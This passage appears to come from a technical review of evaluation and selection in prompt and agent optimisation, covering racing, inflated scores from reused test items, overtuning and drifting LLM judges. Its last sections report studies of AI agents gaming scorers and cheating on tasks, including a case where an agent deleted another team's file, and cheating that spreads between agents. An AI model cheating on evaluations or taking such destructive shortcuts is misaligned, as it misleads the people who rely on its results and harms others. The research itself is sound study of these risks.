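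*HERO* (2026) describes an optimiser that tests four new prompts against the current one on the same 50 examples, then uses two more batches of 50 where they seem most useful. It adopts the best new prompt if its estimated improvement exceeds one point, even if the improvement isn't statistically significant. If all five prompts were equally good and the differences again had a variance of 0.1 per item, at least one new prompt would pass that threshold on the first 50 examples about 70% of the time. A second race among all the prompts that passed during the search then picks the final one.

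### Searching and making the final choice

A second race makes sense because the search and the final choice need different amounts of evidence. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, using scaffolds, the programs that coordinate an AI agent's model calls and tools. Scoring new scaffolds on a random subset of the 300 search items produced scaffolds nearly as good as scoring them on all 300 did, but giving the search no scores produced much worse ones.

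Partial scores were less reliable for choosing between similar candidates. Luo and colleagues replayed 24 fully scored searches, using only 60 items for each scaffold after the first ten, and looked at pairs whose full scores differed by at most three points. When each scaffold had its own random set of items, the partial scores put 63% of these pairs in the right order. Using the same random set for all of them raised this to 65%, and using a shared set of items on which earlier scaffolds' results had varied most raised it to 73%.

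Their method therefore tests each scaffold on 60 items during the search, then uses successive halving at the end, carrying over the earlier results. Across four benchmarks and two search systems, it needed about half as many evaluations as full scoring and usually had a higher average score.

In *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) race new versions of an agent's instructions, tools and control flow in every round. The current version runs on the same tasks throughout and can't be eliminated. A new version replaces it only if it scores higher. Racing reduced validation runs by 60% while still finding a version close to the best.

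They also prove a limit on regret for a single round. With high probability, the chosen version is worse than the best one by at most an amount that adds up the possible errors from every stage. Its possible loss relative to the current version depends only on the last stage, because the current version is never eliminated.

The optimiser learned from some of the tasks in the race when it wrote the new versions. The limit therefore includes a term for the gap in performance between those tasks and the validation tasks, and more runs per task can't reduce this term. Liu and colleagues say the result applies to a finite pool of tasks and doesn't guarantee improvement from one round to the next.

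## Reusing the same test items over generations of candidates

The tests and bounds behind racing assume that the candidates were fixed before any of them was scored, so that the error in each one's score averages zero over repeated draws of the messages. An optimiser breaks this assumption because it writes new prompts based on earlier scores. If it scores the new prompts on the same messages, their scores may be too high on average even before anyone picks a winner.

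*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that its method gives valid large-sample confidence intervals after a prompt search. The proof covers a shortlist that is frozen when the search ends and then scored on separate items, but not the scores that guided the search. In the paper's experiments on MMLU-Pro, relying on the winner's own score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

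### Three ways reuse inflates scores

Suppose the engineer keeps one prompt at a time, called the incumbent. In each of 20 generations, a model rewrites it in four ways, and the engineer scores the rewrites on the same 50 messages. The best rewrite replaces the incumbent if it scores higher.

The loop produces 80 rewrites. The highest of 80 independent standard normal errors averages 2.4, compared with 1.0 for the highest of four. This part of the inflation comes only from the number of comparisons and would be just as large if the model had written all 80 prompts in one batch.

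The rewrites can also overfit the selection set. If the engineer shows the model some messages that the incumbent got wrong, the model can add rules that fix those messages but help with few others. Overfitting can happen even if the model never sees a message, because every generation starts from the prompt that scored best on these 50 messages, and wording that happens to suit them carries over into the next rewrites.

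Each generation can end in five ways, since any of the four rewrites may replace the incumbent or none may. If the model's random choices are held fixed and scores affect its writing only through the choice of incumbent, the loop could end after 20 generations with any of $5^{20}$ prompts, about 95 trillion, depending on the test messages. The earlier limit on average inflation, $\sqrt{\ln m/(2n)}$, still holds if $m$ counts all of these prompts. With 256 messages, the limit is 25 points, compared with 9 points for 80 rewrites written in one batch. Both figures are upper limits, and the real inflation should be much smaller because rewrites of one prompt are so similar.

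The third effect comes from the incumbent's luck. It won partly because these messages happened to suit it, and its score stays too high because the engineer never draws new ones. Every later rewrite has to beat that score.

### A model of one generation

Hu and Tang model what happens within a generation when the loop uses fresh items. Let $\Delta_k$ be the true gain of rewrite $k$ over the incumbent and $\hat\Delta_k$ its measured gain on $n$ items. Then

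$$\hat\Delta_k=\Delta_k+c+\eta_k .$$

The true gains are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. All $K$ rewrites share the error $c$ because they are compared with the same incumbent on the same items. The error $\eta_k$ is specific to rewrite $k$, and its variance $e_\eta^2$ is half the per-item variance of the difference between two rewrites, divided by $n$.

The measured gain of the top-scoring rewrite exceeds its true gain by an average of

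$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K+\mathbb{E}[c],\qquad \sigma^2=s^2+e_\eta^2,\qquad h^2=\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewrites' measured gains, excluding the error they share. $h^2$ is the fraction of the variance in those gains that comes from true differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for $K = 4$. With fresh items, $\mathbb{E}[c]$ is zero.

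For the engineer, suppose that the difference between two rewrites has a variance of 0.1 per item, as before, and that their true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 50 messages, $e_\eta$ is $\sqrt{0.05/50}$, or 3.2 points, so $\sigma$ is 4.4 points and $h^2$ is 0.47. The overstatement is

$$0.53\times4.4\times1.03\approx2.4\text{ points}.$$

The winner appears to be 4.5 points better than the average rewrite but is only 2.1 points better. With 16 messages, the overstatement would be 5.1 points.

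The loop also rejects any rewrite that doesn't beat the incumbent, which makes the bias worse when most rewrites are harmful. In Hu and Tang's example, a single rewrite whose true effect is a loss of one standard error passes 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain is on average 1.53 standard errors too high. With 50 messages and the same variance of 0.1 for the difference from the incumbent, one standard error is 4.5 points. A rewrite that makes the prompt 4.5 points worse would, when adopted, appear to improve it by 2.3 points on average.

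To check the model, they repeatedly split a large set of scored items in two, picked each generation's winner on one part, and measured it on the other. With 16 items for selection, the winner's true lead over its generation's average was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. The model predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.06, or 0.03 when it used the actual distribution of true effects instead of a normal curve.

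### What happened over whole runs

In Hu and Tang's main study, a language model rewrote its own instructions for up to 20 generations, producing four rewrites in each. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were GSM8K, classifying questions into 50 types (TREC), and classifying bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77). Each run started from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." and reused one selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items throughout. The researchers measured true performance on 600 held-out items.

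The design and hypotheses were fixed in a dated plan before the first run. The examples of mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool of items, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives averages over eight runs in which the loop adopted any rewrite that scored higher than the incumbent, a rule known as greedy acceptance.

| Model and task | Held-out gain with 16 / 64 / 256 items (points) | Final inflation with 16 / 64 / 256 items (points) |
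|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 ($p=0.058$). On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy did not improve.

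Some of this inflation was there from the start, because 16 items can be easy by chance. With the starting instruction's own inflation subtracted, the remaining inflation averaged 13.6 points over the last ten generations with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. Most of it appeared early; with 16 items, it already averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations.

In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items, including those the loop rejected. On TREC, at least 75% of first-generation rewrites improved on the one-sentence instruction. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the instructions made little difference. The longer a loop runs, the more chances these mostly harmful rewrites have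 to score well by luck.

### Lock-in

A measured gain is the rewrite's score minus the incumbent's. If luck raised the incumbent's score by 10 points, each rewrite's measured gain is 10 points too low, unless the same luck also raised the rewrite's score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It would act like a stricter test, keeping out some harmful rewrites but also blocking real improvements.

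The results are consistent with lock-in but don't establish how much it matters. With 16 items, the measured gains of rewrites adopted in the first generation were too high by 9.1 points on average, almost exactly the 9.0 that the model predicts. The match holds only on average, since in one setting the gains were too high by 12.9 points and the model predicts 7.0. Later rewrites had to beat an incumbent that had already won on the same items. The measured gains of those that succeeded were too high by 5.2 points, while the model predicts 9.7 for fresh items.

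In the runs with full held-out scores, the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% after the tenth. On held-out items, the share fell only from 50% to 16%. This difference is weak evidence that the loop was missing improvements, because most of that 16% improved by less than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement. The share with larger held-out gains fell from 32% to 2.3%, about as steeply as the selection-set share.

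Drawing a new selection set in every generation should reduce lock-in. Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items and three runs per method, and the held-out gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when the loop reused its items. With new items, the loop adopted 33 rewrites instead of 16, and a larger share of them were harmful (39% against 25%, a difference that wasn't significant). This is weak evidence, because there were few runs and those with new items had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. Still, it suggests that when most new candidates are bad, an incumbent with a lucky score can help by keeping the loop from adopting some of them.

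### Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite

One possible remedy is to require stronger evidence before adopting a rewrite. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. The first was McNemar's test at the 5% level, which compares the number of items that only the rewrite got right with the number that only the incumbent got right. The second, select-then-confirm, picked the best rewrite on half of the selection set and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used a pilot study to estimate how good rewrites usually are, then adopted one only if its estimated gain, after allowing for luck, was positive. With 16 items, the averages over the four settings were as follows:

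| Rule | Rewrites adopted in 32 runs | Held-out gain (points) | Final inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 | 7.2 | 16.7 |
| McNemar's test | 3 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Pilot-based rule | 50 | 5.0 | 15.9 |

None of the stricter rules improved on greedy acceptance over whole runs. Select-then-confirm and the pilot-based rule both finished about two points behind it, and neither difference was significant. Scores were much less inflated with McNemar's test, but only because almost no rewrites passed it. A rewrite needs a measured gain of at least 31 points to pass the test on 16 items, and on TREC, using the test meant missing most of the available improvement.

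The stricter rules did help with single decisions on fresh items. There, greedy acceptance with 16 items lowered true accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the pilot-based rule raised it by 0.28, mainly because it adopted rewrites in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. Lock-in may explain why this advantage disappeared over whole runs, since greedy acceptance automatically becomes stricter as the incumbent's score becomes more inflated. Hu and Tang tested PACE, a sequential test designed for such loops, only on single decisions.

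### Two widely used prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang also studied GEPA and MIPROv2, two prompt optimisers that keep many candidates instead of one. GEPA has a language model study the current prompt's mistakes on training examples and write new versions. It returns the version with the best score on a reused validation set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions, then searches among them using the validation scores. Hu and Tang ran both optimisers with newer Qwen models, with five runs for each row.

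| Optimiser and task | Validation items | Gain on validation set (points) | Held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

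A larger validation set made GEPA's scores far more accurate but did not clearly improve the prompts it returned. Both sizes had the same evaluation budget, so GEPA kept a pool of 91 candidates with 16 items but only 9 with 256 items. For MIPROv2, which had about the same list of instructions in both cases, the larger set doubled the true gain on TREC. These figures concern the scores the optimisers use for selection, whereas GEPA's developers report their results on separate test sets.

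Comparing the two optimisers also roughly separates the effect of the number of comparisons from the effect of writing candidates in response to scores. Given the number of candidates, Hu and Tang's model predicts that 16 validation items would overstate GEPA's gain by 14.1 points on TREC and 12.6 on Banking77. The actual figures were 26.5 and 18.8. For MIPROv2, the model predicts 9.0 and 7.7, and the actual figures were 5.5 and 6.6. The overstatement exceeded what the number of candidates explains only for GEPA, which builds on its earlier winners. But GEPA and MIPROv2 differ in other ways, and the model's predictions are imprecise.

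The problem persisted when a newer Qwen model refined an instruction that already worked well. Loops with 16 items showed average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the held-out changes were −1.5 and 0.2 points.

Scoring only the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop never used removed the bias from the reported gain. When the loop selected on 16 items, this also reduced the typical error in a single run from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as the average true gain in those runs, 6.2 points. All these experiments used Qwen models and short tasks with automatic scoring, and none involved code or agents.

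### Overtuning in hyperparameter searches

The same problem arises when people tune a learning algorithm's settings (hyperparameters) on a validation set. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn compared random search, which ignores earlier scores, with Bayesian optimisation, which uses them to decide what to try next. They ran each method 100 times on 64 datasets, trying 250 configurations per run.

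To isolate the effect of adapting to scores, one study looked at all the configurations proposed at each step, not just the winners. If the gap between validation and test scores is larger for later proposals, selecting the luckiest one can't be the reason. The gap grew in this way for Bayesian optimisation on 41 of 48 classification datasets, but regression tasks were surprisingly resistant. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) used random search with 30 configurations per run, and lists this as a limitation because adaptive methods could overfit more.

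Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, ask whether a search replaces a good configuration with a worse one. If $w_t$ is the incumbent after $t$ evaluations and $v$ again stands for true performance, overtuning is

$$\max_{u\le t} v_{w_u}-v_{w_t}.$$

This is the part of regret that the search could have avoided by keeping an earlier incumbent. Inflation alone doesn't cause it.

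A reanalysis of seven large collections of published searches measured the overtuning in each run as a fraction of the largest true improvement that any incumbent had made over the first configuration. About 60% of runs had no overtuning. In about 10%, the search ended with a configuration worse than the one it started from. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had barely helped.

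The searches in this analysis used random sampling or fixed grids, so comparing many candidates on one noisy validation set is enough to cause overtuning, even if no candidate is written in response to earlier scores. In a further comparison, Bayesian optimisation was slightly more likely than random search to overtune, but the loss was about a quarter smaller when it did. One of the two Bayesian methods also found configurations that were slightly better on test data. An adaptive search can therefore choose better candidates even if its scores are more inflated. More data and repeated cross-validation reduced both overtuning and inflation. Schneider and colleagues suggest racing as one way to keep the computation for such careful evaluation manageable.

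### Research agents on MLE-bench

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) studied agents that write and improve machine-learning programs for up to 24 hours. The agents worked on 22 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark based on Kaggle competitions, and were measured by how often their final program would have won a medal. Each agent used validation scores to guide its search and submitted the program with the highest score. The validation score of AIDE, an existing agent, kept rising during the search, while its test performance levelled off and then fell slightly.

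Choosing the final program by its test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. For two of the four agents, this worked as well as using test scores throughout the search. For the other two, which always built on the best-scoring program so far, it closed more than 60% of the gap. Most of the loss therefore came from the final choice among programs the agent had already written.

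The 9 to 13 points measure regret, not inflation, and they probably overstate how much a better selection method could gain. The comparison picks the program with the highest test score and then awards medals on that same score, so it is also subject to the winner's curse.

In the follow-up *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) questioned whether reuse had caused the decline. In the earlier setup, each agent scored its own programs, often on different splits of the data. The new system used one fixed search set, hid its labels from the agents and did the scoring itself. Between 24 and 72 hours, the agents' average percentile rank against human competitors rose from 71.8 to 76.0 with these changes and stayed at about 56 without them.

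Choosing the final program on the reused search set also worked almost as well as choosing it on a set the search hadn't used. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, inconsistent scoring rather than memorised data caused the decline, though they expect overfitting could appear with more computing power. They changed the data split, the hiding of labels and the scoring together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The search set held a tenth of each task's labelled training data. For many Kaggle tasks that is probably far more than 256 items, the size at which reuse did little damage in Hu and Tang's loops.

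### Would irace's new instances help?

irace adds new instances as it goes, so it doesn't reuse a fixed selection set in the way these loops do. None of the experiments above tests its schedule on candidates written by a language model, and AdaEva, which did race such candidates, didn't report how much the winners' scores were inflated. What follows is therefore inference.

New instances should dilute an elite's earlier luck. If its average over $n$ old instances is too high by $b$ points, and its results on $m$ new ones are unbiased, its pooled score is too high by

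$$\frac{n\,b}{n+m}.$$

If an elite's score on 16 instances is 13.6 points too high, as the average incumbent's was in Hu and Tang's late generations, adding one new instance would reduce the error only to 12.8 points. One is the default at the start of an elitist race. Sixteen new instances would halve the error, and 112 would reduce it to 1.7 points. The real reduction would be smaller because irace also uses the new instances to choose among candidates, which makes them part of the selection set.

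The elitist rule should preserve some lock-in because newcomers must run on the old instances, where the elite was lucky, and those results count in every later comparison. New instances would reduce this advantage at the same rate as they reduce the inflation in the elite's estimated performance.

Turning off the elitist rule would remove the old results from the comparison, but the TREC experiment with new items in every generation suggests that this could make the final choice worse. The analogy is loose because the TREC loop replaced the incumbent after any measured improvement, while irace eliminates a candidate only after finding a significant difference. irace also creates settings by sampling near its elites, without reading individual failures. If a language model wrote the candidates, the engineer could reduce direct fitting by showing it mistakes from a separate pool, as Hu and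 Tang did in their main study.

All of this depends on having new instances to add, and an engineer with 200 labelled messages will soon run out. irace then repeats old messages with new random seeds, but this can't remove the luck in which messages the engineer labelled.

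## Evaluations that change or can be gamed

New messages dilute a lucky score because each one brings a new, independent error. They help much less if the evaluation drifts, so that the same prompt would score differently later, and not at all if the scorer makes a consistent error that favours some prompts over others.

### Messages from the same few weeks

F-Race assumes that instances arrive independently from one fixed distribution. Suppose instead that the engineer's messages come from a few particular weeks, and that the difference between two prompts varies from week to week. One prompt may be better at recognising complaints about late parcels, which fill the inbox during a postal strike. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the difference per message within a week, and $\omega$ the standard deviation of its weekly averages. With $n$ messages spread evenly over $r$ weeks, the standard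 error of the average difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\omega^2}{r}}.$$

Adding messages from the same weeks shrinks only the first term. Suppose the prompts are equally good in the long run, $\sigma^2$ is 0.1 and $\omega$ is 2 percentage points. With 800 messages from four weeks, a test at the 5% level that ignores which week each message came from finds a significant difference 14% of the time. The rate is 51% with 8,000 messages from the same four weeks, and 6% with 800 messages spread over 40 weeks.

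Instances often follow patterns over time, so Birattari and colleagues suggest grouping those that follow the same pattern and tuning a separate candidate for each group. The engineer could race prompts once for ordinary weeks and once for the weeks after a product launch. This only helps with patterns the engineer already knows about, and it leaves fewer messages for each race.

### What pairing protects against

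Suppose the prompts are now used to write replies to customers, and another language model, the judge, grades each reply out of 100. If the judge starts grading every reply 5 points lower halfway through the race, the race still eliminates the same prompts, as long as the surviving prompts' replies to each message are all graded at the same time. The shift then cancels out of every comparison, just as the difficulty of a shared message does, and only the reported averages fall.

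Pass-or-fail grading gives less protection, because a stricter judge changes its verdict only on borderline replies, and one prompt may have more of these than another. Suppose 75% of prompt A's replies pass and 70% of prompt B's do, but 20% of all A's replies barely pass, compared with 5% of all B's. If a new version of the judge fails all the borderline replies, A falls to 55% and B to 65%, so their order reverses even though both are held to the same standard.

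### Stored results on an old scale

Pairing also fails when a race compares scores from before and after a change in the evaluation. irace does this by design, because it stores the elites' results and runs only the new candidates on old instances.

Suppose an elite scored 75% in an earlier round and the judge has since become 5 points stricter. The elite would now score 70%, so a newcomer that scores 73% is really 3 points better. But on the old messages, irace would put the elite 2 points ahead. This follows from the elitist rule, but no one has measured it in a real run.

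If there are 60 old messages and the difference between the two prompts' scores has a variance of 0.1 per message, the elite scores higher than the newcomer on those messages about 69% of the time. If the judge had not changed, the figure would be 23%. The race would seldom eliminate the newcomer over such a small gap, but a user who needs only one prompt takes the top-ranked one.

New messages help here because the new judge scores both prompts on them. With $n$ old messages and $m$ new ones, the newcomer's measured lead averages $(3m-2n)/(n+m)$ points. The engineer therefore needs more than 40 new messages before the newcomer, which is the better prompt, leads on average. An elitist race starts with only one new message.

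A more lenient judge causes the opposite error. Newcomers that are no better than the elite appear 5 points better, and the log records progress that hasn't happened. If the engineer has kept the old replies, the new judge can grade them again. If the model that writes the replies has changed, the engineer has to rerun the elites, which takes 180 evaluations for three elites and 60 messages.

### How much a new judge changes the results

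*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the responses fixed and replaced the judge. It used four datasets and two series of judges, one of increasing size and one of successive releases. Judging improved robustly only from the smallest model to the next size up, and no new release was robustly better than the one before it.

The order of the candidates can change too. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same proposals, derived from machine-learning conference submissions.

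| Judge | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Share of the top 30% that changed | Pairs of proposals tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not significant | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Picking a new top 30% at random would replace 70% of the old one, so a turnover of 59% is close to random. The judges' scores also varied somewhat between repeated runs, so part of the turnover would have happened without a new version.

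Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change that affect a race differently. When the whole scale shifts, the engineer can convert old scores to new ones. When the judge starts to weigh qualities such as soundness and novelty differently, some proposals change rank. No conversion can restore the order, so the engineer has to grade everything again. In their data, a single conversion curve corrected the average but removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed.

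The third kind is a loss of resolution. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and tied scores don't help a race choose between candidates. The judge still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so an engineer who read only the comments might not notice the problem. On code reviews, the same version's scores still separated good work from bad.

### Detecting a changed judge

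When scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have graded. The current judge regrades these items at regular intervals. The items and the human grades stay the same, so any change in the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones must come from the judge.

Li's monitor works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by some factor after each regraded item. If the judge hasn't changed, that factor averages 1, and the probability that the stake ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however often the engineer looks. In Li's comparison, the usual practice of running a 5% test after every new result raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. Racing with repeated tests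 has the same weakness.

In Li's experiments, the monitor detected an unannounced change of judge version in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. The new version graded 3 to 7 points higher on a 100-point scale, so the 5 points in the irace example are a realistic size, though Li's judge became more lenient.

The monitor tracks the average gap, so it would miss a judge that reordered the anchor items without changing that average. It also can't detect what *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift, in which the judge stays the same but agrees less with people because the cases it grades have changed. If customers start complaining about a product that didn't exist when the engineer chose the anchors, only new human grades can show whether the judge handles those complaints well.

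### Busy servers and changing winners

For agents that use tools, the machines they run on are another source of drift. Lopez-Ibanez and colleagues warn that an irace run isn't reproducible if the results depend on running time or system load. Suppose each task has a 30-minute limit, and a quick agent needs 10 minutes while a more thorough one needs 28. If a busy server makes everything take 20% longer, the quick agent finishes in 12 minutes and the thorough one runs out of time. Running more tasks during the same busy afternoon won't correct this, just as adding more messages from the same week won't.

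Drift also makes it less clear which candidate is best. Suppose prompt A is 10 points better than B on the first 100 messages and 5 points worse on the next 900. B is 3.5 points better on average over all 1,000 messages, but a race that drops B after the first 100 never collects the data that would show this.

*Best of Both Worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2018) studies best-arm identification when scores can change arbitrarily and the best candidate is the one with the highest total score over the whole period. The paper proves that testing candidates uniformly at random achieves the optimal error rate in this case. When scores are stable, that strategy wastes evaluations on bad candidates. The paper also proves that no method can, in general, be optimal in both cases, so choosing to race means relying on the evaluation to stay stable.

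### When the scorer rewards the wrong thing

Even an evaluation that never changes can favour the wrong candidate. Write candidate $j$'s score on item $i$ as

$$s_{ij}=v_j+b_j+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $v_j$ is its true performance, $b_j$ is what it gains by exploiting flaws in the scorer, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise that averages zero. With more items, the average score approaches $v_j+b_j$. If $b_j$ is the same for every candidate, it cancels out of the comparisons, as a shared shift does. If it differs, the race finds the candidate with the highest sum.

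Suppose an honest candidate is right 72% of the time, and another is right 60% of the time but gains 15 percentage points by gaming the scorer. Their measured scores then average 72% and 75%. Because the two candidates behave so differently, the table assumes that the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.2 per item, the top of the range in Hu and Tang's experiments.

| Items | Chance that the gaming candidate wins | Winner's average true performance | Inflation from luck (points) | Inflation from gaming (points) |
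|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68% | 63.8% | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| 500 | 93% | 60.8% | 0.3 | 14.0 |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 60.0% | 0.0 | 15.0 |

Testing on more items almost eliminates luck but makes the choice worse and the winner's score more misleading. A held-out set wouldn't reveal the problem if the same scorer graded it, because the gaming candidate would score about 75% there too. The guarantees of Hoeffding races and successive elimination don't help either, because they protect the candidate with the highest expected score, whatever that score measures.

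A search that tries many candidates is also more likely to find one that games the scorer. If 2% of rewrites do so, a batch of 80 has an 80% chance of containing at least one. If the rewrites' true performance has a standard deviation of 3 points, a rewrite that gains 15 points by gaming the scorer will nearly always win.

A prompt can benefit from a judge's biases without anyone intending it. If the judge favours long replies, a prompt that happens to produce them gains points on every message. Yang and colleagues found that stronger judges were less biased by answer length and by the order in which answers appeared, but still showed both biases. Asking the judge several times doesn't remove such a bias. Yang and colleagues found that panels of repeated judgments added little when the errors were correlated.

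### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- **Regressional.** Choosing a high score also selects for whatever separates the score from the goal. The winner's curse is the case where that difference is luck.
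- **Extremal.** The score tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values. Slightly longer replies may be better, while very long ones are worse.
- **Causal.** The score and the goal go together without one causing the other. If good replies often contain an apology, adding an apology to a bad one raises its score but doesn't fix it.
- **Adversarial.** Someone who knows the measure pursues a different goal by exploiting it.

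Adding items solves the regressional problem only when luck is the cause. A fixed bias that differs between candidates is also regressional, and adding items doesn't remove it. In a search with a language model, the types can blend together, because a bias that one rewrite exploits by accident can be exploited deliberately once the model is shown which rewrites win.

### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. The table combines the tracker's rates with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

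| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, each scenario ran five times, or about 125 runs per model, so Astra's 0.8% would come from a single run. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The order near the top of the table is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be luck.

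These rates don't show how many points cheating adds to a score. Gray Swan's definition also covers shortcuts that do damage without fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was using. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives a figure closer to $b_j$. The study ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every run for cheating. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. The 15.4-point difference is an upper limit on what they gained by cheating, because a model that cheated on a task might also have solved it honestly. Differences between models matter more for a race. Cheating raised some models' pass rates as much as fivefold, and one model never cheated under the standard instructions.

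The cheating rate also depended on the prompt. It fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest of three prompts, but four models cheated more when told not to. Two prompts for the same model can therefore differ in $b_j$, and a race on raw pass rates will tend to favour the one that leads to more cheating.

### Catching cheats during a search

An engineer could count any run in which a detector finds cheating as a failure. In the example with the two candidates, catching a little over 20% of the gaming would shrink the 15 points to less than 12, which is enough to put the honest candidate ahead. But if a search produces several gaming candidates, the detector may miss one of them entirely, and that candidate would keep its full 15 points.

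Detectors miss some cases of cheating. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in agents' runs and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported from past evaluations, but it warns that its tool may have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in the tasks, so that a program can reliably detect when an agent takes one. This method can't count other kinds of cheating.

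Discarding a cheating candidate may also not be enough if the model that writes the next generation has seen it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a cheat that had passed, 94% cheated, as did 34% of those that saw one an AI reviewer had rejected. The cheating carried over to new problems, where the rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen no earlier work.

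Although these were teams of agents, a prompt optimiser that shows a model its best candidates or its failures exposes the model to earlier cheats in much the same way. An elite that games the scorer could pass the trick to its descendants, as a lucky elite passes on its luck. Scoring candidates on new instances would not expose the trick, although it would expose the luck.

### Changing the test on purpose

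A developer can game a benchmark without access to its test items. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model a developer who knows which tasks a benchmark covers and trains for those at the expense of others that matter to users. They prove that if a published, fixed set of tasks leaves anything out, there are always cases in which the developer's best response is worse for users than the best available model.

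Drawing the tasks at random from a hidden set gives the developer a reason to improve more broadly, but every round of results reveals some of the tasks. In the simplest version of their model, the loss to users after $t$ rounds of $k$ tasks each is at most

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+N},$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks that matter and $B$ is the largest difference between two models on any task. The loss can't exceed $B$ anyway, so the formula is informative only until the developer has seen about a third as many tasks as there are in total. It still shows a conflict for anyone who sets the size of a test. More tasks per round make each score more precise, but they also tell the developer more about what the test rewards.

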